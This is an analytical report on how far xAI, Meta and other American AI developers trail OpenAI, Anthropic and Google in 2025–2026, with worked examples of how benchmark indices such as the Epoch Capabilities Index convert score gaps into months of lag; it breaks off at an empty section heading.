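# How far Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon trail the leading AI labs, and how well the gap can be measured

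## Which companies are being compared, and what does "months behind" mean?

A handful of companies train general-purpose AI models, which answer questions, write software and carry out longer jobs on a computer. People who follow the industry usually treat OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) as the leaders. Four other American companies build the same kind of model and have mostly trailed those three: xAI (Grok), Meta (Llama and its successor, Muse), Microsoft (MAI) and Amazon (Nova and Ergo). Commentators often express the gap in time, saying that a company is "six months behind". That is a measurement only if somebody has chosen a test, a date to count from and a company to measure against.

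Each family includes several models at once. Anthropic offers Claude as Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, OpenAI's GPT-6 comes as Astra, Sol and Luna, and Google uses the name Flash for its fast, cheap models. A company's place in a comparison depends on its best model. Its smaller models therefore don't affect its place unless it has no recent large model, as happened to Google in 2026.

Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 (Condon and O'Brien, *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*, 2026), and xAI renamed itself SpaceXAI that July (Gizmodo, 2026). According to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*, Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's AI work after the disappointing launch of Llama 4 and brought in Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, to lead it. The models that followed are called Muse.

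This comparison counts only models that a company built itself. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all run cloud services through which customers can rent other developers' models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, credits outside models such as Claude for much of the strength of Google's service, but those models don't show what Google can train. Products assembled from other developers' models are excluded for the same reason. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, released a coding tool in October 2026 called Copilot Fusion, which divides its work between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, put it two points below Claude Opus 5.5 on an index of coding agents. Counting Fusion would place Microsoft almost level with Anthropic, partly because Fusion uses Anthropic's own models.

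### Benchmarks, the frontier and lag

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. FrontierCode 2.0, a recent example from the software company Cognition, has 132 tasks from real open-source projects and tests whether the person who maintains the project would accept the model's change. An attempt that fails any essential check scores zero. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran every task three times in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 46%.

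One benchmark covers one kind of work, and a model that writes good code may be poor at physics. A composite index combines many benchmarks into a single number. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which Fortune (2026) calls "closely-watched", is a weighted average. Version 5, which came out on 27 October 2026, has nine parts in four areas of equal weight:

| Area (25% each) | Benchmarks and their weights | What the model has to do |
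|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% | Among other things, work through long office projects with thousands of files, and answer questions about professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% | Change real software, and complete tasks by typing commands |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% | Carry out research workflows, and solve research-level physics problems |
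| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% | Recall facts without making them up, and answer very hard expert questions |

Opus 5.5 ranked first when version 5 appeared, with 58 points. FrontierCode has a weight of 15%, so the model's 46% on it contributed about 7 of those points. Opus 5.5 led only three of the nine parts, however. Meta's Muse Wonder Full had the best result on GDP.pdf, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had the best on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A model's score also depends on its reasoning effort, the setting for how much computation it uses to think before it answers. At low effort, Opus 5.5 scored 35. Rankings of companies generally use the highest setting.

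The frontier is the best score that any released model has reached by a given date on a given measure. It rises when somebody releases a better model, and it never falls. Lag is the time between the frontier reaching some level and a follower reaching that level. Take two invented companies, Alder and Birch, and a test with a top score of 100:

| Release date | Company | Score | Frontier after the release |
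|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Alder | 40 | 40 |
| 10 March | Alder | 48 | 48 |
| 10 June | Alder | 55 | 55 |
| 10 July | Birch | 48 | 55 |
| 10 September | Birch | 58 | 58 |
| 10 October | Alder | 57 | 58 |

In July Birch reaches 48. Alder reached that score on 10 March, so Birch is four months behind. Birch is also seven points behind, but that gap is hard to interpret without knowing how quickly scores usually rise. A second way of computing lag starts from that rate. In September Birch releases a model that scores 58, the highest so far, so its lag falls to zero and it holds the frontier. In October Alder releases a model that scores 57, which puts Alder one month behind Birch.

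Real release dates are less clear-cut than the ones in the table. Google had begun giving selected users access to its Gemini 4 Carbon model by 28 October 2026, the day Artificial Analysis published the model's score. *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) dates the model to 10 November. The 13-day difference hardly matters when measuring a lag of a year, but it is a large part of a one-month lag.

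People are interested in the lag largely because the shorter it is, the less time a few companies can gain by slowing down on their own. Suppose the leading labs stopped improving their models for six months, by choice or under a law that bound only them. If followers kept up their pace, one three months behind would catch up halfway through the pause and be ahead by the end, while one a year behind would still be trailing. This assumes that a follower could keep up its pace without a leader to learn from, which may well be false.

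### Who counts as a leader

At the start of 2026, benchmark scores supported the usual list of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the three leading labs. When Artificial Analysis launched version 4.0 of its index in January, the top scores were 50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 49 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 48 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* called it a three-way tie. In February Google took first place, with 57 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview against 53 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. xAI was still not usually counted among the leaders. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) said it had spent three years trying to compete with "the leading AI labs", with mixed results. However, xAI stood second, a point ahead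 of Google, in a March ranking by human votes that Stanford HAI (2026) reproduced.

By the summer the list no longer matched the index. On 17 July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six labs with a model above 50, and Google was not among them. Anthropic had 60, OpenAI 59, China's Moonshot AI 57, xAI 54, and Meta and China's Z.AI 51 each. The same article says that one or two labs at a time had held the frontier for most of the period since late 2022, which is hard to reconcile with any fixed group of three.

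In August xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 61, which Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) described as in line with OpenAI's best model and behind only Anthropic's. That week Axios described SpaceX and Meta as "long stuck in AI's second tier" and now on their way out of it. But John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, told Axios that the two had not caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic, and a Meta employee said the company still felt behind. The article described Google as a challenger whose position had become shakier after departures that included its chief scientist. Axios therefore treated only OpenAI and Anthropic as leaders, and a lag "behind the leaders" would have meant a lag behind those two.

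On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 4.2 of its index, which ranked the labs in this order: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Moonshot AI, Z.AI, Google. This contradicts the usual grouping, since Meta and xAI, supposedly in the second tier, ranked above Google, supposedly one of the leaders.

Google's release schedule is a more likely cause of its low ranking than the new version of the index, which doubled the weight of tasks that developers cannot see in advance. Google had slipped before that version came out. Fortune reported on 3 September that Google's best model stood tenth on the index and that Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3 had overtaken everything Google offered. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said that the flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June, but it was still missing in September. Google was therefore competing against Claude Fable 5.1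 and GPT-6 Astra with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from a line that it designs for speed and low cost. The ranking was accurate about what Google had on sale but a poor guide to what it was able to build.

SemiAnalysis, by contrast, placed Gemini eighth or ninth in mid-2026, "depending on how you count", and did not expect the next generation, Gemini 4, to reverse Google's decline. That forecast was wrong, at least on the Artificial Analysis index. On 30 September, 26 days after its seventh-place ranking, Google began to give selected users Gemini 4 Argon, its first proprietary model above the Flash class in more than seven months. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a score of 53, level with GPT-6 Astra, and described Google as one of the top three labs again.

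Google has stayed in the top three since. When version 5 of the index was released on 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places and Argon was sixth. A day later, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first, with 59 points. By 18 November, Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, was third with 61 points, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

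The firm keeps replacing the tests, so the scores in this history do not form one continuous series. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 57 in February but scored only 30 on the version in use at the end of September. Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on that version but were seven points apart on the next one. Comparing the order of the labs on a given day is safer than comparing points across months, though even the order can change with the test.

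Meta's lag in months depends on which leading lab it is compared with. On 4 September, Meta trailed Anthropic but not Google. If its lag were measured against the weakest of the three leading labs, the figure would have changed abruptly when Argon came out at the end of September, regardless of what Meta was doing.

From here on, "the frontier" means the best model from any developer at a given time, including Moonshot AI, xAI and Meta. "Leading labs" is shorthand for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, even when one of them is behind the frontier, as Google was for part of 2026.

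## How is a test score turned into a number of months?

Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests in its index, so its scores from February and September 2026 are not directly comparable. Measuring how far a company has trailed over several years requires a scale that stays usable when tests are added or dropped. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to be such a scale. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, calculates it from more than 50 benchmarks and publishes one score per model. There are several ways to compute a lag from these scores and the models' release dates, and they can give different results for the same model.

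### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most benchmarks are useful only for a short time. Once the best models score close to 100%, the test can't separate them, and a test that is hard enough for new models is too hard for old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both do very well on WinoGrande, an old and easy test. Researchers also rarely run every model on every benchmark, so many pairs of models have few results in common. The paper, which Google DeepMind funded and partly wrote, proposes a method for dealing with both problems, and the ECI uses a revised version of that method.

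Epoch AI explains the idea through chess, where puzzles have ratings as well as players. A player will usually solve a puzzle rated well below them and fail one rated well above. In the same way, the ECI gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, on a single scale. Each benchmark also has a slope, α, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The formula that joins them comes from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams:

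expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. More capable models score above 50%, and the curve flattens as it nears 100%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 but very different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
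|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate a model's capability from its score. If the only evidence about a model is a 72% score on ARC-AGI, its estimated capability is about 150. The same score on WeirdML would imply about 157, because a model has to be much further above WeirdML's difficulty to reach 72%. A steep benchmark like ARC-AGI distinguishes well between models of similar capability, but only within a narrow range.

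Capability, difficulty and slope have to be inferred from the scores, which is possible because different models have taken some of the same tests. Suppose one model has taken an easy test and a medium one, and another has taken the medium test and a hard one. We can compare the two models by their scores on the medium test, then use their other scores to place the easy and hard tests on the same scale. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Their program started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them all to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

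The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65, which is hard to interpret on its own. The ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Every other model is scored relative to those two.

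In the paper's original units, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The ECI scale sets these models at 130 and 150, so 0.84 of the old units equals 20 ECI points. OpenAI's o3 scored 2.51, which is 0.70 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet and converts to 130 + 20 × 0.70 / 0.84, or 146.7. Epoch AI's August 2026 table lists o3 at 147.1, so newer data and a different fitting method changed its score by less than half a point.

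The newer method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each unknown rather than a single best value. The published ECI is the mean of its range. The method also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. To get a score, a model now needs at least four results between 10% and 90%, since results near either end carry little information. According to Epoch AI, the fit uses only benchmark results. This matters for measuring lags because, if the calculation assumed that newer models are better, a steady rise in scores over time would not be evidence of progress, and a weak company's late release might score higher because of its date.

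Epoch AI stresses that a single ECI score means nothing in isolation, but differences between scores are meant to be comparable, so a step from 140 to 150 should represent as much progress as one from 100 to 110. These differences can be roughly translated into practical terms using the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. When the ECI came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of that horizon.

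### How this differs from a weighted average

Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method, a weighted average. A gain of ten percentage points on a benchmark with a weight of 15% always adds 1.5 points, whether the model has gone from 50% to 60% or from 85% to 95%. On the ECI, by contrast, the first gain would be worth about 2 points and the second nearly 6 if ARC-AGI were the only evidence.

How much a benchmark affects a model's score depends on how sharply it separates models at that model's level and how noisy its results are, not on weights that Epoch AI sets by hand. Old tests can therefore stay in the calculation after they become too easy for the best models, because they still help to place weaker ones.

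A weighted average of current tests works badly for old models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a page by yaroslavvb, applies one such average, version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, to models of every date. The 2023 models score so low on its hard tests that their order is unreliable. The index placed a small model, Solar Mini, above several stronger ones, so yaroslavvb removed it by hand.

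The ECI also has weaknesses. Some of its data come from developers' reports, which may favour their own models, although Epoch AI adds its own tests and independent leaderboards to reduce this bias. A highly specialised model can get a low score despite being excellent in its field. And because the calculation estimates everything together, new results can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. The ECI is still better than the weighted average for comparisons over several years, mainly because it doesn't start again with each new set of tests. The weighted average has an advantage when comparing models on a single day, because they have all taken the same tests.

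### Three ways to get from points to months

**Matched-score lag** is the method that put Birch four months behind Alder. It measures the time from the release of the first rival model that scored at least as high as the follower's model to the release of the follower's model. yaroslavvb uses this method to compare proprietary models with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so the lag is 3.4 months. On the ECI, where Gemini 3 Pro was the first to reach GLM-5.2's level, the lag is 6.9 months. The best proprietary model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, but its nine-point lead doesn't affect the lag.

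**Trend-converted lag** is the follower's gap to the frontier in points, which matched-score lag ignores, divided by the frontier's usual rate of progress. Epoch AI puts that rate at 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Another Epoch AI analysis, which starts in April 2024, gives about 15. The frontier therefore gains between 1.17 and 1.25 points a month.

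Ho and colleagues made a rough calculation of this kind in 2025. The ten best models, including models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, scored within about 0.2 units of each other on the paper's scale, and the frontier was rising by an estimated 0.55 units a year. That puts the tenth model a little over four months behind the first. The 95% confidence interval for the yearly rise was 0.45 to 0.67 units, which would put the gap between 3.6 and 5.3 months.

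The two methods can disagree badly when no new model takes the lead for a long time. GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. If a company had released an exact equal of GPT-4 the day before it was overtaken, its matched-score lag would have been 11.5 months, because OpenAI had reached that score that much earlier. Its trend-converted lag would have been zero, because no model scored higher. Both results are correct, since the company was nearly a year later than OpenAI but its customers would have lost nothing by choosing its model. Such long leads have since become rare. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between GPT-4 and June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks in the lead.

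**Average distance between two curves** compares groups instead of single models. Plot the best score that each group has reached so far against time, and each group gets a line that climbs in steps. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag at a particular level, and averaging it gives one figure for a whole period. Epoch AI has published two such figures:

- Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. The data end in December 2025.
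- Open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January 2026. The average gap in points was 8.

A lag of four months is hard to reconcile with a gap of 8 points. If the frontier rises by 14 to 15 points a year, 8 points corresponds to 6.4 to 6.9 months. It would correspond to four months only if the frontier rose by 24 points a year. Epoch AI also describes 8 points as similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Part of the discrepancy may arise because the curves rise in steps. A large jump by the leader adds many points to the gap but doesn't change the time between the curves at scores below the jump. Whatever the cause, lags calculated by different methods should not be ranked together.

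### Two models worked through

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, and xAI released Grok 4.3 Beta nine days later. To find their lags, one needs the history of the frontier. Epoch AI's August table lists hundreds of models and settings, but only a few set a new record in the relevant period:

| Release date | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro (OpenAI) | 148.04 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150.00 |
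| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 150.48 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.43 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 154.72 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 155.85 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 157.91 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 161.29 |

Muse Spark scored 154.57. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than that, and the first model to reach it was GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December. Muse Spark followed on 8 April, 118 days or 3.9 months later. Grok 4.3 Beta scored 148.94, just above o3-pro's score, so the first model to reach it was GPT-5, released on 7 August. Grok 4.3 Beta followed on 17 April, 253 days or 8.3 months later.

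For the trend conversion, the model to beat is GPT-5.4 Pro, which was still the best on both release days:

| | Muse Spark | Grok 4.3 Beta |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | 154.57 | 148.94 |
| First model at least as good | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5 |
| Matched-score lag | 3.9 months | 8.3 months |
| Gap to GPT-5.4 Pro | 3.34 points | 8.97 points |
| Trend-converted lag at 15 points a year | 2.7 months | 7.2 months |
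| Trend-converted lag at 14 points a year | 2.9 months | 7.7 months |

The two methods agree reasonably well here, with both putting Meta's Muse Spark about three or four months behind and xAI's model about seven or eight. But the agreement is more fragile than it looks, particularly for Muse Spark.

OpenAI's "Pro" models are enhanced versions that use more computation on each answer. Including them makes sense if the question is what the leaders were able to build, but a comparison of standard models could reasonably leave them out, provided it also leaves out the followers' heavier versions. Without the Pro models, Muse Spark's first match would be Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3 Codex, which both came out on 5 February 2026, and its lag would fall from 3.9 months to 2.0. Grok 4.3 Beta's lag would stay at 8.3 months, because its first match, GPT-5, is not a Pro model.

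Muse Spark was also only 0.15 points below GPT-5.2 Pro, far less than the margin of error. The data behind Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models come from a different run of the same index, in which Muse Spark scores 155.11 and GPT-5.2 Pro 154.19. With Muse Spark ahead, its first match becomes Claude Opus 4.6 and its lag is again 2.0 months, although neither company had changed anything. Such jumps are a weakness of matched-score lag, and they happen because frontier scores rise in uneven steps. A model with 150.00 points is matched to GPT-5, released in August 2025. Half a point more would match it to Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, and cut its lag by 3.4 months, but almost three further points would not change the lag.

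The trend conversion has a different weakness because a single frontier release can add months to a lag within days. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, six days after Grok 4.3 Beta came out. Grok's gap to the frontier grew from 9.0 to 12.4 points, and its trend-converted lag grew from 7–8 months to 10–11 months. Its matched-score lag grew by six days over the same period.

xAI's best model on 17 April was Grok 4.20, not the newer Grok 4.3 Beta. xAI had released Grok 4.20 on 17 February, and it scored 154.25. The first model to reach that level was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, on 11 December, 2.2 months before Grok 4.20. An estimate of xAI's lag on 17 April should use Grok 4.20, because a lower score for a later model doesn't mean that a company has lost the ability to build the earlier one. On that basis, xAI was 4.2 months behind, about half the lag of Grok 4.3 Beta.

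### Why the lag rises between releases

A company's lag grows by one month for every month it releases nothing, because its best model stays the same while the date moves on. When it releases a better model, the lag drops at once. A graph of the lag over time therefore looks like a sawtooth, with steady climbs separated by vertical drops.

Meta is an extreme case of how much a lag can change with the date of measurement. In April 2025 it released Llama 4 Maverick, which has 133.04 points in Epoch AI's August table. OpenAI had passed that level on 12 September 2024 with o1-mini and o1-preview, so Meta was 6.7 months behind on the day of the release. Meta then had no better model in the table for a year, and by 7 April 2026 its lag had grown to 18.8 months. The next day, Muse Spark cut it to 3.9 months. All three figures are correct, so a writer could make Meta look nearly level or far behind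 by choosing the date.

Release-day figures understate how far a follower trails on average, because its lag is smallest on the day it releases a model and grows until the next release. Suppose a company releases a model every six months and each is four months behind on release day. Its lag grows from four months to ten before the next release, so it averages seven. A company that released equally late models every two months would average five. More frequent releases therefore reduce the average lag even if the models are no closer to the frontier when they appear.

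The sawtooth also affects the leaders. When a lab loses first place, its lag starts to grow, even though it may be only weeks from releasing a better model.

### Why the same gap can mean fewer months

How many months a point represents depends on how fast the frontier is moving. According to Epoch AI, the frontier rose by about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Grok 4.3 Beta's gap of 9 points therefore equals a little over seven months at the new rate, whereas it would have been 13.5 months at the old one.

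When the frontier speeds up, a follower can fall further behind in points while staying the same number of months behind. Suppose a follower matches the frontier's scores exactly six months late. While the frontier gains 8 points a year, the follower trails by 4 points. If the frontier speeds up to 15 points a year, the gap grows to 7.5 points over the next six months, although the follower is still exactly six months late.

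A lag is the time since the frontier passed the follower's present level. The time the follower needs to reach the frontier's present level may be quite different. A follower that is 9 points behind and gains 10 points a year will take nearly 11 months to reach the leader's level of today, and the leader will have improved by then. To catch up, the follower has to improve faster than the leader.

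### The range for each developer

The trend conversion can give a lag for every day, not just release days. The ranges below use ECI data from early 2026. They compare each developer's best model with a straight line through the frontier, and this line rises by about 15 points a year from April 2024. A negative lag means the developer was ahead of the line.

| Developer | Smallest lag (months) | Largest lag (months) |
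|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 (December 2024) | 5.7 (September 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (February 2025) | 7.1 (February 2025) |
| xAI | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) |
| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) |

The leading labs have also been far behind at times, but for less time overall. OpenAI was almost six months behind the line just before it released its first reasoning models, which is further behind than Meta was at its closest. xAI's smallest lag is slightly shorter than Anthropic's. Meta and xAI differ from the leading labs mostly in how far behind they fell at their worst.

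Anthropic's smallest and largest lags fall in the same month because a company's lag grows between releases and drops when it releases a better model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, cut Anthropic's lag by almost six months in a day. The largest lags in the table are peaks just before such drops, so they are a poor guide to a typical month.

When models are compared with a fitted line, even the leader can count as late. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the ECI for 84 days from June 2024, yet Anthropic's lag never fell below 1.2 months, because the line ran above the best model released by then. Google's minimum lag is harder to accept. The version of Gemini 1.5 Pro released in May 2024 has only 127.12 points in Epoch AI's August table. If that had been enough to beat the line, Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have beaten it too, with 130 points five weeks later. Most likely, the calculation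 combined the May release date with the score of the September version, which has 132.71 points.

The choice of release date also affects xAI's maximum gap of 11.5 months. That maximum falls in April 2025, when developers gained access to Grok 3, but Epoch AI lists the model's publication date as 17 February. Using the February date would stop the gap from growing about seven weeks earlier and so lower the maximum by more than a month and a half.

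## How far behind has xAI been?

On the ECI, xAI was about two weeks behind the frontier in July 2025 and about nine months behind in June 2026. The table covers the main Grok models from the end of 2024, using Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. A few scores differ from the August ones because Epoch AI recalculated the index. The last column converts the gap in points to months at 14 points a year.

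| Model | Release date | ECI | Best ECI that day | First model at least as good | Matched-score lag (months) | Trend-converted lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 (December version) | 12 Dec 2024 | 130.76 | 136.64 (o1-mini) | o1-mini, 12 Sep 2024 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Grok 3 (launch) | 17 Feb 2025 | 139.07 | 142.67 (o1) | o1, 17 Dec 2024 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Grok 3 (developer access) | 9 Apr 2025 | 139.07 | 144.63 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | o1, 17 Dec 2024 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
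| Grok 4 | 9 Jul 2025 | 146.91 | 147.51 (o3-pro) | o3, 16 Apr 2025 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 17 Feb 2026 | 152.09 | 156.22 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Grok 4.3 Beta | 17 Apr 2026 | 149.16 | 158.55 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 Jul 2026 | 153.90 | 162.48 (Claude Fable 5) | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 Dec 2025 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 Aug 2026 | 156.15 | 162.48 (Claude Fable 5) | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 Feb 2026 | 6.2 | 5.4 |

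The data have no scores for Grok 1 (November 2023), Grok 1.5 (March 2024) or Grok 4.1 (late 2025), and they end before Grok 4.7. For the first two models, we can only give a rough minimum lag. Unless Grok 1 was as good as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, xAI started at least seven months behind. Unless Grok 1.5 was as good as GPT-4, it was at least a year behind, though mainly because no other company had beaten GPT-4 until four weeks before Grok 1.5 came out.

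Over the period in the table, xAI kept pace with the frontier but didn't catch up. Its best score rose by 25.4 points between Grok 2 and Grok 4.6 while the frontier rose by 25.8, so the gap widened slightly, from 5.9 points to 6.3. In between, xAI gained on the frontier for seven months, lost ground for a year and then began to recover.

### Catching up, December 2024 to July 2025

From Grok 2 to Grok 4, xAI gained 16 points while the frontier gained 11. Much of xAI's improvement came with much more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 12 times as much computation to train Grok 3 as Grok 2.

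The starting point is less certain than it appears in the table. xAI first released Grok 2 in August 2024, but the score is for the December version. If the August version had been equally good, it would have led the ECI, because the best score at the time was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.00. That assumption is risky because developers often improve a model without renaming it. For example, Anthropic's October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored four points higher than the June original.

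Even the December lag of 3.0 months depends on a small difference in scores. Grok 2's first match is o1-mini, from September, because Grok 2 scored 0.76 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June. If it had scored 0.76 points less, its first match would have been Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the lag would have been 5.7 months.

Grok 4 came within 0.6 points of the frontier. Its matched-score lag was still 2.8 months, because OpenAI's o3 had been out since April with almost the same score. Nobody had moved far beyond that level in the meantime, so the half-month figure better describes what a customer would have noticed. Grok 4 was briefly first on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*.

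### The slide after Grok 4

OpenAI's GPT-5 came out 29 days after Grok 4 and scored three points higher. Gemini 3 Pro doubled the gap to six points in November. By early February 2026 the gap was more than nine points, or eight months at the usual rate of progress. The true gap was probably smaller, because Grok 4.1 had come out by then but has no score.

A shortage of computing power is unlikely to explain xAI's lag. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took more than seven times as much computation as training GPT-5. It labels both estimates speculative, but they would have to be very wrong for GPT-5 to have used more.

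Grok 4.20 brought xAI back to about three months behind in February 2026. The August data had put the release-day lag slightly lower, at 2.2 months.

Grok 4.3 is harder to interpret because its scores conflict. On the ECI, the beta version that xAI released on 17 April scored three points less than Grok 4.20. But Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026), published on 30 April, gave the new model 53 points, four more than the latest version of Grok 4.20. One reason may be that Epoch AI's score is for the beta. Measurement error could also be responsible, since the 90% confidence intervals on the ECI overlap (149.3 to 154.1 for Grok 4.20 and 147.8 to 150.6 for Grok 4.3 Beta).

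The improvement that Artificial Analysis found was also uneven. Grok 4.3 improved most on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, where it gained 321 points. The test uses Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns the results of one-to-one comparisons into points. Grok 4.3's score for following instructions stayed at 81%. On a test of factual recall, it gave more correct answers than Grok 4.20 but was also more likely to make up an answer when it lacked the correct one. Grok 4.3 would therefore rate higher on an index that gives a lot of weight to professional work than on one that doesn't. Even on GDPval-AA, it was far from the frontier, trailing GPT-5.5 by 276 points, which means it would be expected to win about 17% of comparisons between the two.

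### Was xAI seven months behind in March 2026?

In mid-March 2026, a user of the social network X wrote that xAI was seven months behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Elon Musk replied. The available account of this exchange, Basenor's *Is xAI Really 7 Months Behind?* (2026), is a poor source. It is a blog post by a shop that sells Tesla accessories, and it relies on a 14 March post by Sawyer Merritt, who writes about Tesla on X. It reports that Musk "engaged" with the claim but doesn't quote his reply or explain how the user arrived at seven months.

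The blog quotes Musk's statement from the day before that xAI "was not built right first time around". It adds that ten of the company's twelve founders had left, and that Musk had hired two senior people from the coding company Cursor to address Grok's weakness at programming. But its account of the competition is not very reliable, because it names OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the models to beat at coding when both were about a year old.

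The ECI gives a way to check the number. xAI's best model with a score on 14 March was Grok 4.20, and each of the three rivals had reached its level at a different time:

- Google had done so with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, 3.8 months earlier.
- OpenAI had done so with GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 3.1 months earlier.
- Anthropic had done so with Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, 1.2 months earlier.

Seven months was therefore too high an estimate of xAI's lag behind OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, though it was possible for OpenAI. If Grok 4.20's true score was at the bottom of its confidence interval, the first OpenAI model to match it would be GPT-5, from August 2025, and xAI would have been 7.2 months behind OpenAI. It would still have been 3.8 months behind Google and 3.6 months behind Anthropic.

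The measured gap also depends on which model is used. According to Basenor, business customers got access to Grok 4.20 through xAI's API only on 11 March, and the model was still a beta. Judging xAI by Grok 4 instead would have put it almost eleven months behind. But xAI placed second that same month in the ranking by human votes that Stanford HAI reproduced. The claim fits xAI's next model better, since Grok 4.3 Beta was 8.3 months behind when it came out in April.

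### The recovery of July and August 2026

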